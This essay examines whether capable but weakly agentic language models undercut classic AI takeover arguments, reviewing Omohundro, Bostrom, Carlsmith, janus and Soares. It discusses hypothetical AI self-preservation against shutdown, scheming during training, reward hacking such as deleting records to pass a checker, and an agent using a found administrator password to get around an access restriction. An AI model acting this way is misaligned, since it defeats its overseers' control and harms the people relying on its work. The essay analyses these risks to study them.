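# What capable but weakly agentic language models imply for AI takeover arguments

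## What do the classic takeover arguments say, and where do they need an agent?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. A takeover argument is an argument that capable AI systems will cause one. The best-known takeover arguments date from between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They concern a system that seeks power because power would help it achieve its goal. The first broadly competent AI systems were language models, which did not look much like this. A chatbot of the early 2020s would write an essay, translate a letter or fix a program when asked, then do nothing until the next request. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this shows that the takeover arguments are wrong, shows that they are only premature, or does not affect them.

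Much of the dispute depends on agency, which here means the degree to which a system makes plans toward outcomes, carries them out and adjusts them when obstacles appear. A weakly agentic system can do many tasks when asked but shows little persistent goal pursuit, meaning that it seldom keeps working toward the same goal after setbacks, over long stretches of activity, or across sessions and situations. This description fits the chatbots of 2020 to 2024 well, but the agents of December 2026 only in part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from August, describes AI agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common, and notes that one popular kind, OpenClaw agents, had already raised security and alignment concerns.

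### Language models and the software around them

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and continues it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. In pretraining, they have the network predict text from an enormous collection and adjust its numbers when a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world and will continue whatever text it receives. Nothing in pretraining rewards it for changing anything outside the text.

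Developers then train the base model further. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward can be based on human preferences, which is how companies turned base models into polite chatbots. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the reward depends on an outcome a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. According to the same survey, gains since January 2025 in what models can do have come increasingly from these later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

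The last piece is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act repeatedly. A user states an objective in plain language, and the model writes a plan and picks a first step, such as running a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that language models "aren't particularly agentic on their own" but can behave agentically inside such a system. The product may therefore count as an agent even if the model alone does not.

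### Omohundro's chess robot

The modern form of the argument goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because advanced AI of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of the accompanying lecture, applies the idea to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so rewriting its own software would serve the robot's goal very well. But a careless rewrite might change the goal for all later versions, so the robot has a reason to get its goal clearly stated and to protect it. It also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and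 Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. According to a theorem from economics, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some fixed score, called a utility function. Finally, the robot can't play chess if it is switched off, and it can play more if it has more matter and energy. Omohundro concludes that such a machine would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other computers and steal resources.

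A short calculation shows how the shutdown step works. Let V be the value, by the robot's own goal, of the chess it will play if it stays on, and let p be the probability that someone switches it off first. The expected value is then (1 − p)V. An action that lowers p by d adds dV, so the robot has a reason to take any such action that loses it less than dV in other ways. This holds even if the robot has no fear of death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic. But the calculation doesn't apply to a system whose behaviour does not depend on how much chess happens tomorrow.

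Omohundro's version includes V by definition. The lecture defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and adds that neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all face the same pressures. The phrase "of any design" therefore covers all goal-seeking systems, however they are built, but not all competent ones. A program that answered questions superbly and pursued nothing would fall outside the definition, so it would show that the theory doesn't describe all powerful AI without refuting the theory itself.

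### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the reasoning into two theses that philosophers still cite in roughly the original words. One is the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ..." Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is an end that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine could therefore have the sole purpose of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating the decimals of pi forever. Bostrom was arguing against the hope that greater intelligence brings benevolence with it. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom cautions in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to install.

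The prediction about behaviour comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, because orthogonality alone doesn't imply one. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom discussed five such aims.

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
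- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to serve its present goal later if it still has that goal later. For software that can copy itself, this may matter more than the survival of any one copy.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning makes for better decisions, although an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
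- **Resource acquisition.** Matter and energy can serve almost any goal, at least for an agent with the technology to use them and no equal competitor in the way.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to gather resources. An agent that has made exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued. Bostrom preferred to avoid the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but no drive to do so.

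Together, the two theses imply that the pi calculator has a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and that it will cooperate with people only as long as doing so yields more digits than destroying them would. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed this argument at length for minds that greatly outperform humans in virtually every field.

Both of Bostrom's theses are about agents that already have final goals. Each point on his graph of intelligence against motivation represents an agent, so a system with no final goal has no place on it. A language model can display a good deal of means-ends reasoning on request, such as drafting a plan for a user's goal, but this isn't evidence that it has a goal of its own. Neither thesis gives any reason to expect that the capable systems people build will be agents with final goals.

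### Carlsmith's three properties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses that gap explicitly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021, updated May 2022). His argument concerns systems with three properties.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. A system has strategic awareness if those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A rough test is whether it can predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown, and whether it uses such predictions when it plans.

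Existing systems show that a system can have some of these properties without others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans toward winning, so Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner, but it models only the Go board. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could continue a prompt that announced an excellent business plan. Writing a plan is not agentic planning, because the system does not write it to choose its own actions and reach an objective. Carlsmith thought GPT-3's outputs could not show whether it did some planning internally as it composed text.

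Advanced capability also doesn't logically entail the other two properties. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require agentic planning, and perhaps other powerful tasks won't either. Carlsmith thought people had a quite poor track record of inferring that a machine must plan to do a task because humans do. For example, one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether GPT-3-like systems did any. Capability can also be spread across several programs. Four programs could together automate a chief executive's job: one proposes plans, one predicts earnings, one predicts whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and one splits the chosen plan into tasks. The system as a whole would pursue the company's earnings even though no single program does, so a system can be agentic when none of its components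 is.

There are three practical reasons to expect agents anyway. Agentic planning looks very useful for running a business, an experiment, or anything else that has to work in a new situation without much trial and error. Training a general planner and then adapting it may also be the most efficient way to automate many jobs. And a system trained for something else, such as text prediction, might develop planning on its own. Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness, and said it would be a substantial source of comfort if agents proved not to be uniquely useful.

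Agentic planning requires less than the term may suggest. A system can qualify if it plans only when given a task, even if it doesn't maximise a utility function or have long-term or constant objectives. A model in a scaffold, working through a single assignment, may therefore be an agentic planner in this sense while showing little persistent goal pursuit. Strategic awareness may also arise easily, since training on large amounts of internet text is likely to teach a system about its situation.

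### The six premises

The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline. The short labels below come from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

| Premise | Claim | Does it need an agent? | What else decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | Yes, since planning is one of the properties | Technical progress in capability |
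| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | No; it is a reason to expect agents to exist | Human choices, and which methods are cheapest |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | Yes | Training methods, and what people are willing to deploy |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with damage above $1 trillion | Yes | What situations people place them in |
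| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Yes, but capability does most of the work | How well people and institutions respond |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | No | A judgement of value about the outcome |

No premise rests on capability alone. The closest is the half of Possibility that concerns capability, and language models provide more evidence for that half than for the other.

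The Incentives premise is mainly about people, but Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for safe ones. So the premise could hold even if nobody wants agents for their own sake. It could also fail because people decide the risk is not worth the convenience.

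Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking both depend on the system having objectives. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it mispredicted a share price, it has failed at its objective, but if it steals from the company, it has the wrong objective and may be pursuing it very well. A system with no objectives cannot be misaligned in this sense, though it can still break things or give terrible advice.

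The need for an agent is easiest to overlook in the disempowerment step, which appears to depend only on whether the machines are strong enough. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up, but does not try to spread or to stop people from cleaning it up. An AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in, so it is hard to see why they would fail to contain the problem before it became existential. Without an agent, there may still be accidents, misuse by humans or economic upheaval. These are worth worrying about, but they need different arguments.

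Carlsmith put about 65% on Possibility and about 5% on the whole chain, which implies a joint probability of only about 8% for the other five premises, given the first. Most of the doubt was therefore about what happens after capable agents become possible. The May 2022 update raised the overall figure to more than 10%. These are one person's rough estimates, and Carlsmith called them highly unstable.

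### Three claims that people run together

The sentence "superhuman AI will take over" contains at least three claims, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The claim that capable systems will be agents has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that enough competence makes a system an agent, even if nobody intends it. Tarsney calls this a matter of debate and not at all obvious. The weak form is that people will choose to build agents because agents can replace human labour, which Tarsney thinks is likely. A chatbot with broad knowledge but no particular goals is evidence against the strong form, but hardly against the weak one, which is a prediction about what companies and their customers will choose.

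Instrumental convergence supports the claim that agents will seek power, meaning that they will try to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what they were given. Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful for the agent's goal, let alone pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney defends the thesis but doubts how much it predicts. Even if the thesis holds, the argument for takeover also needs the premise that developers cannot be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. Orthogonality matters here because it implies that a clever system is not guaranteed to have acceptable goals. The difficulty of alignment also matters, and Tarsney is openly unsure how difficult it is.

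The remaining claim is that power-seekers will succeed, which does depend mostly on their capability relative to what people and other AI systems can do to stop them. Writers often support this claim by pointing out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. People also control a good deal of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans.

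## Why did language models seem to count against these arguments?

Language models bear most directly on the claim that a sufficiently competent system becomes an agent. They became good at many tasks through training that did not reward them for affecting the world, and the chatbots of 2020 to 2024 showed few signs of pursuing goals. How much this weakens the takeover arguments depends on whether earlier writers relied on that claim and whether they had systems like chatbots in mind.

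### How predicting text produces competence

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

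In pretraining, the model predicts each token of text that already exists and gets a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 50% and about 4.6 if p was 1%. Lowering the average penalty across an enormous collection of text takes a lot of knowledge. Knowing how to add helps the model predict the last line of a worked sum, and knowing how people take insults helps it predict a character's reply to one.

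Omohundro's chess robot can affect how much chess it will play, whereas a model's predictions in pretraining don't affect which passage it sees next. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes under the name janus, emphasizes this difference. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reasons to make the world's text more predictable, to improve itself and to avoid shutdown. But pretraining never rewards a model for steering toward text that is easy to predict, so janus saw no reason to expect such preferences. Some planning could still develop inside the network, since it might help the model predict people who plan.

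### A model that plays characters

A base model can write a convincing villain and then a convincing saint. Janus therefore called the model a simulator and the characters "simulacra", and compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern a person's movements without sharing the person's aims. Janus also adapted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. The character is gone when the scene ends, and the model has no stake in keeping it. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this view with the safety writing of the 2010s, which compared designs such as agents, genies and oracles. Janus thought GPT was none of these.

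Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names something that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, because it never picked one. They argue that the conversation is likewise "role-play all the way down", with no secret character behind it who has an agenda.

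This offered a fairly mundane explanation for some alarming conversations. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably put its own survival above his. Text on the internet is full of people who fear death and fictional computers that turn on their makers, so a model continuing a tense conversation may well imitate one of them.

This offers only limited comfort. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They thought it was unclear how reinforcement learning would affect their account, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down. They also cite experiments in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. Role-played actions can also do real harm. If a chatbot with access to email tricks someone into sending money, the victim loses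 the money even if the chatbot was only playing a character.

The account does give a reason to expect characters to be impermanent, since a character lasts only as long as the text supports it. But Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily keep to one object in a game of twenty questions if it wrote the object down in a hidden monologue. Scaffolds that store goals and notes similarly help a character's aims persist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since made humanlike personas part of a new version of the risk argument.

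### Why the chatbots were a surprise

In the classic thought experiments, the machine is very good at finding ways to achieve its goal but indifferent to what people intended. Earlier reinforcement learning experiments had produced small, real examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over. In another, researchers rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

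GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could explain that flipping a brick over is not stacking it. It could also discuss why lying is usually wrong and when it might not be. So the first broadly knowledgeable systems understood instructions and ordinary morality well, and had no evident goals of their own. If competence automatically led to goals, and goals led to power-seeking, we would expect at least some signs of both in these chatbots.

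Some critics go further and argue that if chatbots were reasoning like Omohundro's robot and holding back only because they were too weak to take over, a few should have overestimated their strength and made a clumsy attempt, since chatbots make plenty of mistakes. Instead, world domination came up mainly when a prompt or a story called for it. This seems a fair objection to the view that the chatbots had the relevant goals all along, but it has less force if they had no such goals yet.

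Language models' ability to talk about morality is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because moral knowledge makes a system safer only if it affects what the system does. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent system built to calculate pi could understand ethics perfectly well and still go on calculating pi. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, explained how to steal without getting caught, although its training was meant to produce helpful answers to harmless questions.

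### Goals written in plain English

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) discusses language agents, which are language models in a scaffold that stores their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers had filled with such agents. Each agent had a written backstory, recorded what it observed and used the model to plan its day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the neighbours. These agents had goals, and the paper's argument depends on where those goals are stored, not on language models lacking them.

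The design addresses three problems of alignment. With reward misspecification, the score that designers choose fails to capture what they want, as with the Lego brick. A language agent can read the instruction "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and use the model's common sense to interpret it. With goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that worked in training but differs from the intended one in other settings. Researchers trained one agent to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys, and it went on collecting keys when there were more than it could use. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless. The third problem is that people can't easily see why a neural network does what it does, but they can read a language agent's plan.

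Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then revised Carlsmith's estimates, trying both a severe and a mild reduction. They left out his first two premises by assuming that people build artificial general intelligence.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Severe reduction | Mild reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
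| Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The severe version divides the probabilities of two premises by ten and halves that of a third, so the product falls by a factor of 200. These factors come from a judgement about how safe language agents are and how widely people will use them, not from experiments. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find it difficult to assign precise probabilities.

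Yum (2024) replies that systems which are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use, so the net effect on safety may be bad. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original claim was only about humans losing control of an AI system. That seems right, but it limits the good news to the risk of losing control.

The more damaging problem is that the argument depends on how developers build the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that if agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform language agents, developers will have incentives to invest in them. They suggest using reinforcement learning only in modules for narrow tasks. They also consider a future model, "GPT-10", that develops its own goals and slips them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They reply that the model inside a language agent has no information that its outputs are driving an agent, that its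 weights stay fixed while the agent runs, and that anything it stored in the agent's memory would be readable.

This was a reasonable description of many scaffolds in 2023. It fits less well when developers reward the model itself for completing tasks inside a scaffold. The model can then learn much about its situation, and the developers are again relying on a score that may not match the English instruction. The written plan is still useful evidence, but people can no longer assume it contains the whole goal.

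### Can one count the possible goals?

Another argument for danger concerns which goals training would produce. Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* examined whether a model might become a schemer, behaving well in training so that it can gain power afterwards. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to do this, whereas a model that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Since more of the possible goals lead to scheming, one might expect training to produce schemers.

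Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Suppose researchers train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A network could get those 992 right and give any answers at all to the rest. Almost all the functions that fit the training data are useless on new problems, so by the same reasoning the network should learn a useless one, but networks in fact learn to add.

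Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rules out the idea that bad solutions are hard for a network to represent. Researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and found networks that were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance elsewhere. Many were close to the good solution that ordinary training finds. So training heavily favours some solutions, and we can't tell which by counting the possibilities.

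They also doubt that a network has a separate "goal slot" that could hold any goal. On their view, it learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and a goal is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but leave open how such habits would affect the behaviour of agents built on GPT-like models over long periods.

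The best reply came from the researcher Steven Byrnes, in the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay. Byrnes argued that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler specifications and doesn't imply that networks will fail at addition. Byrnes also argued that goals differ from addition. A network that has learned the wrong function will give wrong sums, but a system that already understands its training and plans far ahead can have nearly any goal and still give the right answers, because giving them is the best way to serve that goal later. Such a system's good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of which goal it has.

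Byrnes added that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to think such knowing, strategic scheming is not a realistic possibility. He was also unsure that scheming was a good way to think about current language models. The two sides are therefore closer on chatbots than the title suggests. The counting argument is worrying only if one assumes a capable strategic agent, and the original question was whether competence produces such an agent.

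Experiments with simple game-playing agents don't consistently favour either side. In one game the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. In a maze game, agents learned to head for the corner where the cheese usually was, even when training sometimes put it elsewhere. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states the general inference with the proviso that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The proviso matters because details of the training can supply such a reason.

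### What the earlier writers had predicted

Chatbots would count against the classic arguments if those arguments had claimed that competence alone produces goals. Some of the wording does suggest this. Omohundro opened the 2008 lecture with a claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise Omohundro as holding that advanced systems "of any design would, by default, have incentives" to pursue resources such as computing power. A reader could easily conclude that a powerful language model should have shown these drives.

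For the most part, Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith argued that goal-directed systems would be dangerous, and left open whether competence would bring goals. Omohundro derived the drives for "goal-seeking systems", and Bostrom's prediction concerned "agents having any of a wide range of final goals". Carlsmith came closest to claiming that competence would bring goals, by allowing that text prediction might produce planning that nobody intended, but put more weight on people's reasons for building agents.

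Some criticism of these arguments is still fair, though. As janus recalls, reinforcement learning was the dominant approach among people aiming at general AI in the 2010s, and it naturally produces agents. People therefore had good reason to expect the first general systems to be agents, but they were wrong about what would come first. This expectation had shaped which problems they worked on and made the step from "powerful AI" to "powerful agent" look too small to need defending.

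Retreating to the conditional claim also has a drawback. If only a superintelligent agent could test the theory, nobody can learn much about it from earlier events. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to more recent writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects that they present no theory that data could falsify. (Soares argues separately that success at long tasks involves something like wanting, which would at least make weaker systems relevant.) Even if the conditional claim is true, its condition still needs support, and the chatbots removed one easy source of it.

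### Are chatbots the wrong kind of evidence?

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, accepts almost everything the optimists said about language models but rejects their conclusion. The classic arguments concern systems that, like humans, model the world and quietly search for actions that will bring about what they want. If language models don't do this, the arguments don't apply to them. On this view, studying language models to learn about such systems would be like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a moral debate with a human.

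Ruthenis thought that developers could make language models a thousand times larger, with the same kind of training, and the models would still not develop agency or end the world. But the limits that made them safe would also stop them from making great scientific discoveries on their own. Companies want those discoveries, so they would eventually find a way around the limits and lose the safety too. Ruthenis particularly worried that nobody would notice, because researchers would remember that language models are safe, make a small change, and go on calling the result a language model.

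The forecast about capability looks wrong, since systems built on language models were producing original research by 2026. The effect on the rest of the argument is less clear, and the chatbots' record alone can't settle it. Perhaps usefulness and danger were never as closely tied as Ruthenis thought. Or perhaps the added reinforcement learning was exactly the sort of change Ruthenis warned about, in which case the newer systems don't test a prediction about the older training.

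"Nearly no data" also seems too strong. We now know that a system can be as useful as a 2023 chatbot without being as wilful as a chimpanzee, which people can direct only by offering it something it wants. This could have turned out otherwise. One commenter on the essay objected that language-model agents might become very powerful while doing all their serious planning in readable text, and gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research without being able to plan in any less visible way. Another thought the chance was much higher. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but kept the core claim that later models need not share the limits of current ones.

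### A worked example

A small calculation can separate what the chatbots do and don't tell us. Take two hypotheses. According to H1, competence brings goals, however developers train the system. According to H2, goals come from training on outcomes. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees competent chatbots with few goals. Under H1 this is surprising, with a probability of 0.1, say. Under H2 it is what one would expect, with a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule gives:

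P(H1 | chatbots) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%

This large change should affect what the person expects from the next system trained only to predict text. The probability that it will have goals of its own has fallen from 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) to 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). But under both hypotheses, a system develops goals once developers reward outcomes, so the forecast for a system trained that way hasn't changed.

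The numbers are invented, and much of the disagreement is about what they should be. Someone who agrees with Ruthenis might say that goals appear only above a level of competence the chatbots hadn't reached, which would make the chatbots less surprising under H1. If their probability under H1 is 0.6 instead of 0.1, H1 falls only to 40%. If it is 0.9, H1 stays at 50%, and the chatbots provide no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

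Someone persuaded by Belrose and Pope might add a third hypothesis, H3, on which even training on outcomes produces only habits tied to particular situations. If each hypothesis has a prior of one third, and the chatbots have a probability of 0.1 under H1 and 0.9 under both H2 and H3, then H1 falls to about 5%, and H2 and H3 rise to about 47% each. The probability that training on outcomes produces persistent goals drops from 67% to 53%, which is some reassurance, but not much. More chatbots like these would barely change it, because H2 and H3 make the same prediction about them but differ about systems that developers have rewarded for finishing long tasks.

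## Does success at long tasks require wanting something?

By late 2023, chatbots were doing a great deal with few apparent goals, and some people were asking when the writers who had expected goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) answered them. Soares pointed out that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and argued that this weakness and the lack of apparent goals were more or less the same fact. If that is right, the lack of goals will fade as companies make their models better at long tasks.

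### The argument, step by step

Suppose a company gives an AI agent one week to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. Three things go wrong that nobody foresaw. On Tuesday the conversion program crashes because some records put the day before the month and others put the month first. On Wednesday the new server runs out of disk space halfway through the copy. On Thursday the agent can't open the billing records because a security engineer has restricted access to them.

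Soares's reasoning applies to this job as follows.

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. The agent therefore has to work out new steps as it goes.
3. The new steps have to lead back to the original target. An agent that wandered off toward something else after the Tuesday crash would not finish the migration.
4. So a system that reliably completes long tasks will bring about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
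5. A system that does this "wants" the outcome in the behaviourist sense.

"Wanting" in the behaviourist sense describes what a system does and implies nothing about its feelings or inner workings. In an example Soares borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say that it does, whatever was going on inside it.

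Longer tasks require an agent to return to its target much more reliably after each obstacle. Suppose it returns with probability r each time, independently, so that it gets past n obstacles with probability rⁿ. If r is 80%, the agent gets through the three failures in the migration 51% of the time, but it would get through 30 such failures only about 0.1% of the time. To get through 30 of them half the time, it needs an r of about 98%. But the calculation is the same if a human supervisor puts the agent back on course after each failure.

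Soares had argued elsewhere that even a clever planner couldn't avoid this by writing down every step on Monday, because the plan would have to cover everything that might happen. If any of five things could happen at each of 20 points in the migration, a complete plan has 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion. It is far easier to have something that reasons about each event when it happens.

Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with a thermostat, which keeps a house between two temperatures but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks. It then describes a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, then inspects the burrow before taking the cricket in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during each inspection,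 the wasp repeated the whole routine about forty times. A wasp from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably do better, by noticing that one sort of twig keeps breaking and fetching another sort. Each step up lets the animal cope with more kinds of obstacle, so evolution can favour a little planning long before it produces a human. Similarly, a driver who learns the street map copes better with a new route than one who has memorised turns.

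### What the migration demands

The steps above support a weaker conclusion than the word "wanting" suggests, because much of what people associate with wanting something plays no part in moving the records by Friday.

| Behaviour | Does success demand it? | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure and finding another way | Yes | The agent has to deal with the dates, the disk and the billing records |
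| Keeping the same target all week | Yes | A written note of the target may be enough |
| Staying switched on | Mostly | Someone could restart a stopped agent from its notes, with some delay |
| Getting around limits that people set on purpose | Not if the agent can ask | The security engineer can approve access on Thursday |
| Valuing the outcome for its own sake | No | The records arrive either way |
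| Caring about anything after the task ends | No | What happens to the database on Saturday doesn't affect the result |
| Pursuing the same target in the next job | No | The next job may be to delete this database |

Omohundro's reason to avoid shutdown applies during the week, because an agent switched off on Wednesday may not finish the job. But if the agent's target is only to finish by Friday, it no longer has that reason once the job ends.

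People have temporary goals too. One commenter on Soares's post compared many human wants to an apple-pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without anyone trying to keep it going for its own sake. Another replied that the owner still wants money and status, and that those goals persist. Both points seem right, and they leave open whether an AI's temporary goals serve some permanent one. A person can't easily work all week without some further reason, but it isn't obvious that the same is true of an AI.

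Chess programs show that a system can also be very persistent about a narrow range of obstacles. Soares mentions them as a partial exception to the claim that AI lacked wants, since a good program reaches checkmate however its opponent moves. But as a commenter observed, it does nothing to stop someone from flipping the board. The program plans many moves ahead, but it only deals with obstacles inside the game. An agent that moves databases must handle a much wider range of obstacles, but it might still treat a full disk as a problem to solve and an instruction to stop as the end of the job.

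### Wanting something other than what was asked

Soares separately claims, with even less argument by his own account, that an AI that succeeds at a task must be pursuing some target, though not necessarily the one its developers trained it on or the one its user requested. His main example is humans. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they did so by wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. An alien watching them might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes, but their descendants' invention of birth control suggests that they were not.

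The same thing could happen in the migration. Suppose that in training, developers rewarded the agent whenever a checking program reported no errors. The agent might have learned to get records across intact, or to make the checker report no errors. On Tuesday, it can stop the crash either by working out each record's date format or by deleting the records that cause it. If the checker doesn't count missing records, both solutions pass. When the disk fills up on Wednesday, either target leads the agent to find more space. An agent with the wrong target can be just as persistent as one with the right target, and the company may discover the problem only when customers complain.

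This is why *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another of the book's online resources, says that tenacity helps "even when the target is not quite right". On this argument, the trouble comes later, when a much more capable system finds unintended ways to satisfy the target. Soares similarly argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may stop doing so once it is smarter.

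Soares combines the two claims to reach a conclusion about shutdown. If a system has become very good at overcoming obstacles and is pursuing a target nobody intended, Soares argues, it will treat people's attempts to switch it off as "just another obstacle."

Success at the migration isn't enough to support that conclusion. On Thursday, the agent could ask the security engineer for access, or it could use an administrator's password found in a settings file. Either way, it has returned to its target after an obstacle. Whether it treats the engineer's restriction as a technical problem to work around, like a full disk, depends on what it learned about people's decisions as well as on how persistent it is. We have reason to worry if training rewarded it for finishing and never penalised it for using stolen passwords.

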